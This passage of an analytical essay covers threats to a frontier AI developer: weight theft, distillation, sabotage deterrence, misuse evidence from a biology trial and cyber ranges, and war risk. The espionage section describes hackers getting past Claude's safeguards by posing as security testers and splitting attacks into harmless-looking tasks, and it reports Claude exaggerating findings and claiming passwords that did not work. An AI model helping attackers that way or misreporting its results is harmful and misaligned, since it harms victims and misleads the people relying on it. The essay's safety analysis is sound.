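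A company that reaches a security level can still eventually be breached by the attackers that level is meant to stop. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most such attacks, but the leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year. If a developer faces ten of these in a year and has an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

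The standard for SL5 is looser still, since a system qualifies if somebody could plausibly claim that it would stop most top-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach this level, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to put in place. Some of their experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

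### What developers have promised

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety policies, and METR found that eleven of the policies included commitments to protect model weights. The commitments differ a good deal. Meta promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous models as far as technically feasible and "commercially practicable". OpenAI listed practices for models with high capabilities, such as access controls, layered defences and audits, without stating a RAND security level.

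Google DeepMind did use the RAND levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. SL2 seems low for a model that could help build a weapon, because SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop well-funded terrorist groups.

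Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models in 2025 was close to SL3. It covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that design an attack specifically for Anthropic.

Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together. Anthropic's policy has listed SL4 as an industry-wide recommendation since its February 2026 revision, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it could otherwise fall behind. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

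This is the logic of the race models, with security as one more precaution that slows a team down. The comparison is not exact, because a company with weak security may lose its lead to a rival that steals its work. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to invest in some security, though not as much as the public would want, since a theft also endangers people who have no stake in the company.

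There is less evidence about how well developers are actually protected. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, but stressed that the companies had not said so publicly. A later blog post, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. It also cites lapses, including a hacker's reported break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and reported unauthorised access through a contractor to Mythos Preview, an advanced Anthropic model, in April 2026. *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from the AI policy institute IAPS, considers most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, which would mean they have not fully reached SL3.

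These estimates all suggest that a determined state could probably break in, though none of them is an audit. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names well-resourced states among the attackers who would find model weights and training infrastructure valuable. A company can't fix the problem quickly, because secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months (War on the Rocks, 2025). The RAND researchers have since proposed a national effort to reach SL5, in an essay published by IFP, an American policy institute.

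### Distillation as partial theft

A rival can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, it asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is a partial theft, because the rival obtains some of the model's abilities but not its weights, and it still needs computing power and a base model of its own. It also chooses which answers to train on, so it can leave out the refusals.

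Nevo and colleagues listed distillation as a way to steal a model, but their experts did not think it especially promising in 2024. The experts put the chance of success below 20% for amateurs, at 20–40% for criminal groups and standard state operations, and at 40–60% for top-priority state operations. They were very uncertain about all attacks specific to AI, and Nevo and colleagues warned that the prospects for distillation could change quickly.

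A rival could steal Magma's new model while Magma is still testing it in-house, but can't distill it until customers get access and there are answers to collect. Distillation therefore mostly shortens Magma's lead after deployment. But Magma's earlier models are already on sale, and a rival that trains on their answers may start much closer behind. The measured lags between developers can't show how much of their progress came from distillation, because they compare only the performance of finished models.

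Distillation is hard to prevent because the rival looks like a customer. A developer can limit how many questions each account may ask, which is one of RAND's SL3 measures, but a rival can open many accounts, and a strict limit annoys honest users. Rules for reporting theft may not cover distillation either. Anthropic (2026) proposed a regulatory framework in June that counts the unauthorised removal or malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. Distillation leaves the weights where they are, so it would not clearly fall under that clause, even if it shortened the developer's lead by several months.

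### Sabotage and the threat of it

A saboteur wants to stop Magma's work rather than use it. In the earlier example, Magma has a nine-month lead. If an attack at the end of month two shuts down its data centre for four months, Magma will still have four months of safety work to do when the centre reopens, and will finish at the end of month ten. Its rival can deploy at the end of month nine, so the plan fails even though nobody has stolen anything.

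A subtler attacker might sabotage the model instead of the building by tampering with the training data or the weights. Magma's earlier safety tests may then no longer apply to the system it has. The RAND levels offer limited reassurance here, since Nevo and colleagues designed them to protect against theft and excluded most threats to a model's integrity and availability from their study.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could make the world safer, because the threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking dominance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, examines a similar world under the name "Threat of Sabotage". The team thinks this world might come about by default but doubts it would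 be stable.

The argument for deterrence assumes that states can see what their rivals are doing. This is plausible at present because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and installations of that size are hard to hide. MIRI's team worries that rivals may get no early warning if a small amount of extra training is enough to turn an existing model into a dangerous one. Deterrence also requires rivals to know which activities are forbidden, so states would have to agree on limits that they can monitor and communicate.

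Detecting a project helps only if there is time to act. The MIRI team compares the time needed to detect and stop a violation with the "breakout time", the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If detection takes two months and a response takes one, deterrence needs a breakout time of more than three months. AI systems that can do AI research might shorten the breakout time drastically, even with limited computing power. States could lengthen it by dismantling data centres, much as the naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could also allow each other more inspection. Such measures would make deterrence start to resemble the international agreement that MIRI prefers.

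States must also be able to strike, by means ranging from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories. But the victim of a cyberattack learns which weakness to repair, so the MIRI team suspects that states might eventually run out of usable methods. A developer's defences also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to get through. In RAND's terms, the ideal is somewhere around SL3. Reaching SL5 would make a developer much safer from thieves but MAIM harder to sustain.

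Supporters of MAIM can correctly answer that no security level protects a data centre from a missile, so a state could still strike after its cyber methods stopped working. But it would then depend on the most dangerous form of sabotage, which its leaders would be least willing to order.

That willingness is hard to judge from history. The MIRI team's precedents include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The team notes that sabotage has usually happened in wartime and that destroying a data centre would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. The Iranian and North Korean cases show that states will also commit sabotage in peacetime, but these were covert operations against much weaker countries, so they are poor evidence that either superpower would openly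 attack the other.

Even a state willing to sabotage a rival's AI project deters the rival only if the rival would lose enough by being caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state has an 80% chance of detecting the project, an 80% chance of then being able to stop it and an 80% chance of deciding to do so. The probability that the project is stopped is 0.8³, or about 51%. If success is worth 10 to the rival and sabotage would mean a loss of 5, the expected value of trying is 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 5, or about 2.3, so the rival goes ahead. Deterrence would work only if the chance of being stopped were above two thirds or the punishment were heavier. The threat can therefore be weak even when each of the three conditions is fairly likely.

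A heavier punishment makes it harder to defend the last premise, that escalation stays under control. Each state would have to know what response to expect for each violation, severity would have to rise without large jumps, and both states would need a way to back down. The MIRI team suggests that states might demonstrate that their strikes would hit only data centres, not cities, but a government under attack might not wait to confirm this before responding. The team rates the risk of war as high in a world that relies on the threat of sabotage, compared with medium in a world of lightly regulated private development. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as medium instead of high, and the risk of misuse as low instead of high.

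Deterrence may also fail to prevent an accident. Two states that trusted each other not to seek dominance could still hurry to build superintelligence for economic reasons, and either might build a misaligned system. A project like Magma also faces the problem that foreign governments can observe the size of its data centre much more easily than the quality of its safety work, so a careful project with a long lead may look to them like the bid for dominance they have threatened to stop.

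### What tight security costs

Security measures slow down a project's own staff as well as spies. Nevo and colleagues expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. Some of their experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, but others thought this was unnecessary or impossible.

Protecting ideas is even more disruptive, because the restrictions have to apply to the people who know them. For protection against standard state operations, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and remote work only from approved fixed locations. Developers would also have to ban AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. At the highest level of protection, some researchers might live on site. Developers would divide their secrets into separate compartments, and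 nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. This last rule is a particular burden, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A safety researcher looking for hidden goals in a model, for instance, may need to know how three other teams trained it.

The experts consulted for that study mostly agreed that stopping a capable state would take strict measures, and that these measures had drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the secrets were important enough to justify them.

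Whether tighter security is worth the delay depends on Magma's lead. Suppose that it cuts the chance of theft from 5% to 2% a month but stretches the six months of safety work to nine. The total chance of theft falls from 26% to about 17%, but the work now takes up the whole nine-month lead. If the same measures stretched the work to only seven months, the chance of theft would be about 13% and Magma would have two months to spare. A developer with a long lead can accept security delays that would use up a seven-week lead.

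Tight security can also keep out people who might notice a mistake. Anthropic wants independent evaluators to have enough access to frontier models to judge their risks, but each evaluator is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for both outside review of the company's risk reports and redactions in what it publishes. Readers can't easily tell whether a redaction keeps useful secrets from thieves or hides a weak argument from the public.

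Secrecy and scrutiny do not always conflict. RAND's SL3 measures include staged attacks by an elite outside team with access to the developer's designs and code, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers at the second of their own five levels. Nevo and colleagues point out that most people who work with a model don't need unrestricted access to its weights. A developer can give them an interface that lets them use the model but not copy it. This is a small limitation for outside evaluators who only need to ask the model questions, but a larger one for researchers who study the weights directly to find out how a model reaches its answers.

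## Misuse of AI by people outside the project

Both a rival distilling Magma's model and a person seeking its help with a crime look like ordinary customers. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define misuse as the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, and note that the system may be working exactly as its designers intended. Alignment therefore doesn't remove this danger, and a model that reliably does what its user asks is also more useful to a criminal.

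Magma can limit misuse of its own model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, screening requests with classifiers (smaller programs that flag dangerous ones), banning suspicious accounts and, as a last resort, withdrawing the model. Nearly all of these measures require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up when it publishes the weights, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The model's trained refusals remain, but they may be weak. When AISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

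Against the misuse of other models, Magma can do little more than warn likely victims or argue for regulation.

### What a safeguard is worth

The value of Magma's safeguards, like the marginal risk of a theft, depends on what an attacker could use instead. An attacker blocked by Magma can still use search engines, textbooks, open-weight models and rivals' products. The fair comparison is between Magma's model and whichever of these would help him most in practice. A rival's strong but well-guarded product may help him less than a weaker open-weight model that never refuses.

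Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 2% chance of carrying out some attack with the internet alone and a 10% chance with full help from Magma's new model. Magma's safeguards stop the group nine times out of ten. When they do, the group turns to the best open-weight model, which has no working safeguards. The chance of an attack is then

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × (chance with the open-weight model)

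If the open-weight model starts out no more useful than the internet and catches up with Magma's model over four months, the safeguards lose their value as follows:

| Months after Magma's release | Chance with the open-weight model | Chance with Magma's safeguards in place | Reduction due to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.8% | 7.2 points |
| 1 | 4% | 4.6% | 5.4 points |
| 2 | 6% | 6.4% | 3.6 points |
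| 3 | 8% | 8.2% | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

In month four, the safeguards still block nine in ten of the group's attempts, as they did on the first day, but the group now loses nothing by going elsewhere. Magma gained four months in which possible victims could prepare. If it releases a better model in month four, the new model's safeguards are useful again, though the world has become more dangerous.

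The same arithmetic can mislead two companies whose models are equally good. Suppose Magma and one rival both sell such a model and no open-weight model comes close. If only Magma has safeguards, the group goes to the rival and the chance of an attack stays at 10%. Each company could conclude its safeguards are pointless. But if both have them, and each independently stops the group nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 3.5%.

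In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release. That same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in AISI's hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. From then on, how much Anthropic's caution protected the public depended partly on how well OpenAI guarded its own model.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared how novices performed with and without language models. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

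The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had some training in safety and in using language models, but no instruction in biology. They had to work out for themselves which methods and materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The tasks imitated reverse genetics, in which a scientist makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.759).

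That result suggests the models were no help, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible effects rather than a test of significance. They estimated that novices were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with language models as with the internet alone, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models probably helped a little, but they may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet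 alone, about 8.7% would succeed with a language model, or about 15.5% at the top of the plausible range. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

Language models helped more with some tasks than others. In cell culture, 69% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

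The same kind of model performs much better on written tests. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models score up to 60% above a baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, while novices often can't. Some laboratory skills may also be easier to learn from a video than from text.

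The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable virologists, though it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. The participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attack harder. But a trained biologist might get much more out of a model than these novices did, and one success among many attempts could be enough for a disaster. The models tested are also out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

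Developers have been more worried about their later models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and that its latest models have stronger safeguards against such research. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the same cases as scientists using the models to develop such weapons. This is a starker claim, because research that could lead to a weapon may have an innocent purpose. If these users were scientists, a trial of novices has little bearing on them.

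Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November 2026 that models would reach a threshold for real harm in cyberattacks, "and soon the bio ability" would too, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The people giving these warnings have inside knowledge but also products to sell, and they don't measure how much the newer models would help an attacker. The only numbers from the laboratory are for models more than a year old.

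### Attacks on simulated networks

A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, so testers can measure its ability without recruiting novices. AISI does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. A range called The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an organisation with industrial equipment, and Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research.

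| Results published | Model | Range | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
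| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The Last Ones is an easy target. Its builders deliberately included a route for the attacker, nobody defends it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

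Zero Energy removed some of these advantages. It has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The two models ran experiments on the network, combined what they learned from different machines and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

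This still falls short of an attack on a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as well as a Windows security feature that did not work properly in the simulation. The range had automatic protection but no staff to notice an intruder and respond. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

Staff who watch the network may matter a great deal. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in all of Irregular's short network-attack exercises but did not break into any fully hardened target. In these tests, it was better at breaking in than the older GPT-5.6 Sol but no better at evading detection, where it succeeded only 52% of the time, compared with Sol's 51%.

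However, few organisations are as well protected as Irregular's hardest targets. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the Zero Energy result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

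None of the ranges tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, such as by disabling many well-run facilities at once and keeping them from recovering. In Zero Energy, the goal was to recover the stored form of one administrator's password, which would let a thief take the company's research but would not shut off a country's electricity. Cooling Tower comes closer to an attack with physical consequences, but AISI left it undefended.

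The speed of improvement is harder to dismiss than any single result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take an expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted. AISI has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so its estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain.

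### How soon unguarded models catch up

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It calculates the lag by matching each open model with an older closed model that performed about equally well. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, a lag of four months. On the cyber ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

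AISI calls this lag preparation time for defenders, and Magma's safeguards gave defenders such time in the invented example. Attackers may also save money when the lag ends. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a range cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Kimi K3, which came out a few weeks after GLM-5.2, fits the estimate. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16, so on this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 was also much weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks. It did not gain full control over what the target runs, the most serious level, on any of 41 flaws, while the best models did so on about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

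The lag could grow again, because Chinese developers have begun to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models after China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba released the newest version of its main model without the weights. If other developers follow, safeguards on closed models will stay useful for longer. But nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

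### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers have used closed models too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into other organisations. It believes the group worked for the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

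The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In a typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

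Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

The campaign shows that determined users can get around a leading developer's safeguards for a while, and that monitoring can catch them later. Over ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned the accounts and warned the victims. With an open-weight model, there would have been no accounts to ban. Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude, so it doesn't know whether they moved to another model.

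How much Claude added is uncertain. A state-backed group could probably have attacked some of these targets without AI, so Claude may have added risk mainly by saving labour. Less skilled criminals could gain more. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claims in its September 2026 report that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. An earlier Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse supports a milder version of this claim. It found that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organise the AI's work, not by their technical skill. Both findings come from accounts that Anthropic caught, so they may not apply to attackers it missed.

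The campaign was espionage. It harmed its victims but was not meant to destroy anything, so it is weak evidence about whether AI could help someone cause a catastrophe.

### How misuse gets in the way of safety work

Misuse can damage a careful project long before it causes a catastrophe. AI developers are obvious targets for hackers, and better hacking tools make the thefts described in the previous section cheaper. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop attacks that cost up to $1 million. If a model can do much of the work for a few hundred dollars, ordinary criminals may be able to mount attacks that a company at SL2 can't stop. The comparison is rough because the cost of the runs in Zero Energy leaves out the risk of getting caught and the many methods of theft that involve bribery. But a developer that set its security level in 2024 has good reason to recheck it.

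A run of attacks can also create a sense of emergency. The Jakarta Post reports that by December 2026 the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department had recently suffered AI-assisted cyberattacks. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world had reached a "tipping point" with AI. He promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027, and hoped for a global agreement.

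An agreement might give Magma's leaders more time, because its rivals would have to slow down as well. But frightened governments may rush out badly designed rules, or pay for more powerful models of their own in the name of defence, which would intensify the race. Inside a company, urgent misuse cases compete with slower research for engineers' time. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers and began work on earlier detection of attacks. This work was justified, but it leaves the engineers who do it less time to study whether the next model is aligned.

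Restrictions meant for criminals can also affect researchers. A model that refuses questions about dangerous viruses may also refuse a vaccine scientist. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires direct access to a model's weights, so a ban on open-weight models would deprive independent researchers of material they depend on. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that defenders can need such models as well. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to contain OpenAI's agents while the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI.

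### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

In its report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic argues that developing models that can do such things should continue because the same abilities are crucial for defence. It says its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. An exercise at AISI provides independent support for this argument. AISI used frontier models to find mistakes in the setup of its own cloud computers, and says that the resulting repairs made those systems materially more secure.

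Defenders have some advantages over attackers. A company can give a model its full source code and network plans, which an outside attacker has to discover. Once the company repairs a flaw, no later attacker can use it. Defenders can also get the best models first if developers give them early access. These advantages are a reason to give new models to defenders, but they don't by themselves justify selling the models to everyone at once. Anthropic's answer doesn't address that difference.

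The pessimistic view is that finding a flaw is only part of the work. Suppose criminals and a hospital use the same model and find the same weakness on the same day. The criminals need one day to prepare an attack, but the hospital needs ten to test a repair and install it without disrupting patient care, so it is exposed for nine days. A faster model shortens the search for both sides but barely shortens the hospital's ten days. The hospital also has to deal with every serious weakness, while the criminals need only one.

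The result would change if the hospital had the model four months before the criminals did, because it could repair most of the weaknesses the model found before the criminals could exploit them. A scanner too old to receive updates would remain vulnerable however long the head start. Haigh's advice after the Zero Energy test addresses both problems. He told organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if they can't repair or monitor them properly.

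Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions an argument against the more alarming forecasts, which is that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, yet its launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that defences and safeguards were working, but it is limited because the public used GPT-5.5 with safeguards and successful spying does not always leave visible damage. Defenders with early access and the staff to use it may well gain as much as attackers, but a small organisation with old equipment probably won't.

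Defenders have fewer advantages in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. AI may speed up the design, but it helps much less with the later steps. Meanwhile, a contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further help from the attacker.

The difficulty of carrying out biological attacks is mainly what protects the public from them. The novices in the trial struggled to work with cells and DNA even with good advice available, whereas a hacker can have a model do most of the work. If better models or automated laboratories removed that difficulty, defenders would not automatically gain a matching advantage, because they would still have to protect whole populations.

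For Magma, this means that blocking customers from hacking would hinder more legitimate work than blocking them from dangerous biology. Security staff need many of the same skills as hackers, so a model that refuses all hacking tasks would also deny them help with repairing systems. Far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, although a block would significantly hinder the vaccine scientists among them. The months before an open-weight model catches up are also more useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can use them to repair software, than in biology, where a few months may not be enough to produce and distribute a vaccine. The length of that period in biology is unknown because AISI's estimate covers only cyber abilities.

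## Wars, pandemics and natural disasters

Pandemics, wars and volcanic eruptions can begin without any involvement from criminals or AI models. Magma has less influence over these hazards than over most other outside threats, but they still affect its work in two separate ways.

A disaster could directly destroy or cripple civilisation before advanced AI could help. This is a state risk, meaning that it accumulates for as long as civilisation is exposed to it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and help countries avoid war. If he is right, each year without one adds to the total risk, however good Magma's safety research is.

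Wars, pandemics and natural disasters that the world survives can still harm safety work indirectly. A war may cut off the supply of chips or destroy a laboratory. A government may take over a project and classify its research. Leaders who fear defeat may accept risks they would refuse in peacetime, as Arthur Compton did during the Manhattan Project.

An asteroid big enough to matter would act mostly through the direct channel. A pandemic could act through either channel. One that only kept people at home for a year would do the most damage to a developer whose security rules allow staff to handle model weights only on site.

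Direct risk is a reason to reach an aligned superintelligence sooner, as long as hurrying does not make it less likely to be aligned. Indirect risk is a reason to do the most easily disrupted safety work while peace lasts.

### War as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe by making other risks worse. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord took the idea from public health. Researchers there divide ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart disease, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. The same question works for catastrophes:

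contribution of a factor = chance of catastrophe as things stand − chance of catastrophe without the factor

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a war between great powers before AGI arrives is 20%, and that the chance of AI then causing a catastrophe is 10% without such a war and 20% after one. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%, or 12%, which is two percentage points higher than it would be without the risk of war. If one such war in a hundred killed everyone directly, that would add only about 0.2 points. A list of disasters sorted by immediate cause would put the two points under AI and leave out the role of war.

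Ord guesses that eliminating great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of this century's existential risk, which would be more than all natural risks combined. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at 0.05% to 2%.

Fear of war can do damage even if no war breaks out. According to Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, competition between great powers drives governments to race for military superiority, become paranoid about their rivals and build secretive bureaucracies. For example, the United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, but the superpowers developed intercontinental missiles and missile submarines during the Cold War, when each feared an attack by the other.

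The idea warrants caution. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and no past war has come close to ending humanity, so the case depends on what new weapons and AI might do. It is also unclear what a world "without great-power war" would look like. A negotiated peace would probably make cooperation on AI easier, but a peace achieved by one state conquering the others could itself be a catastrophe.

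War might reduce the risk from AI by slowing its development. If the chance of an AI catastrophe after a war were 5% instead of 20%, the overall chance would be 9%, compared with 10% if peace were certain. Whether war makes AI more dangerous depends on how it affects chips, laboratories and people's judgement, and a conflict over Taiwan would affect all three.

### A conflict over Taiwan

Taiwan produces virtually all of the world's most advanced AI chips (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025, *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*). Most come from one company, TSMC, which has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. But some of these still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns them into usable components. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

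Suppose fighting stops TSMC's production in Taiwan. Magma would keep the chips it has but couldn't get many new ones. Other companies couldn't quickly replace the lost supply, because a new factory takes years to build and needs experienced engineers, many of whom would be stuck in Taiwan.

A shortage would slow the training of more dangerous models, but it could slow safety research even more. Suppose Magma expected 200 units of computing power a year and planned to use 180 to make its models more capable and 20 for safety. Building a dangerous system takes 360 units and making it safe takes 40, so Magma would finish both in two years. The war leaves it with 100 units a year. The military takes 30, and Magma's leaders, afraid of falling behind, keep 65 for capabilities and leave 5 for safety. The dangerous system now takes about five and a half years, and the safety work takes eight.

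The result reverses if safety research depends mainly on people's time. The research would then still take two years, and the war would have given Magma a margin of three and a half years. Some theoretical work probably does depend mainly on people's time. But Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can experiment on the finished system, and those experiments need computing power.

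The war would have other effects too, and most of them cut both ways:

| Effect of the war | On dangerous development | On safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Few new chips | Slows it, most of all in the United States | Slows large experiments more than theory |
| Government takeover | May end races between domestic companies, but favours military uses | Reduces outside scrutiny |
| Secrecy | Slows the spread of dangerous methods | Slows the spread of safety methods |
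| Fear of defeat | Speeds up deployment | Shortens or removes tests |

Bostrom thinks a pause in AI development that exempts national security could push AI work from civilian companies into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less transparency and perhaps less competent alignment work. That would be close to a government takeover, and a war could have the same effect without a pause.

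The shortage would slow both Magma and its American competitors, but it would probably shrink Magma's lead over Chinese developers. They have less to lose because American export controls already keep most of the best Taiwanese chips out of China. In the race models, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful.

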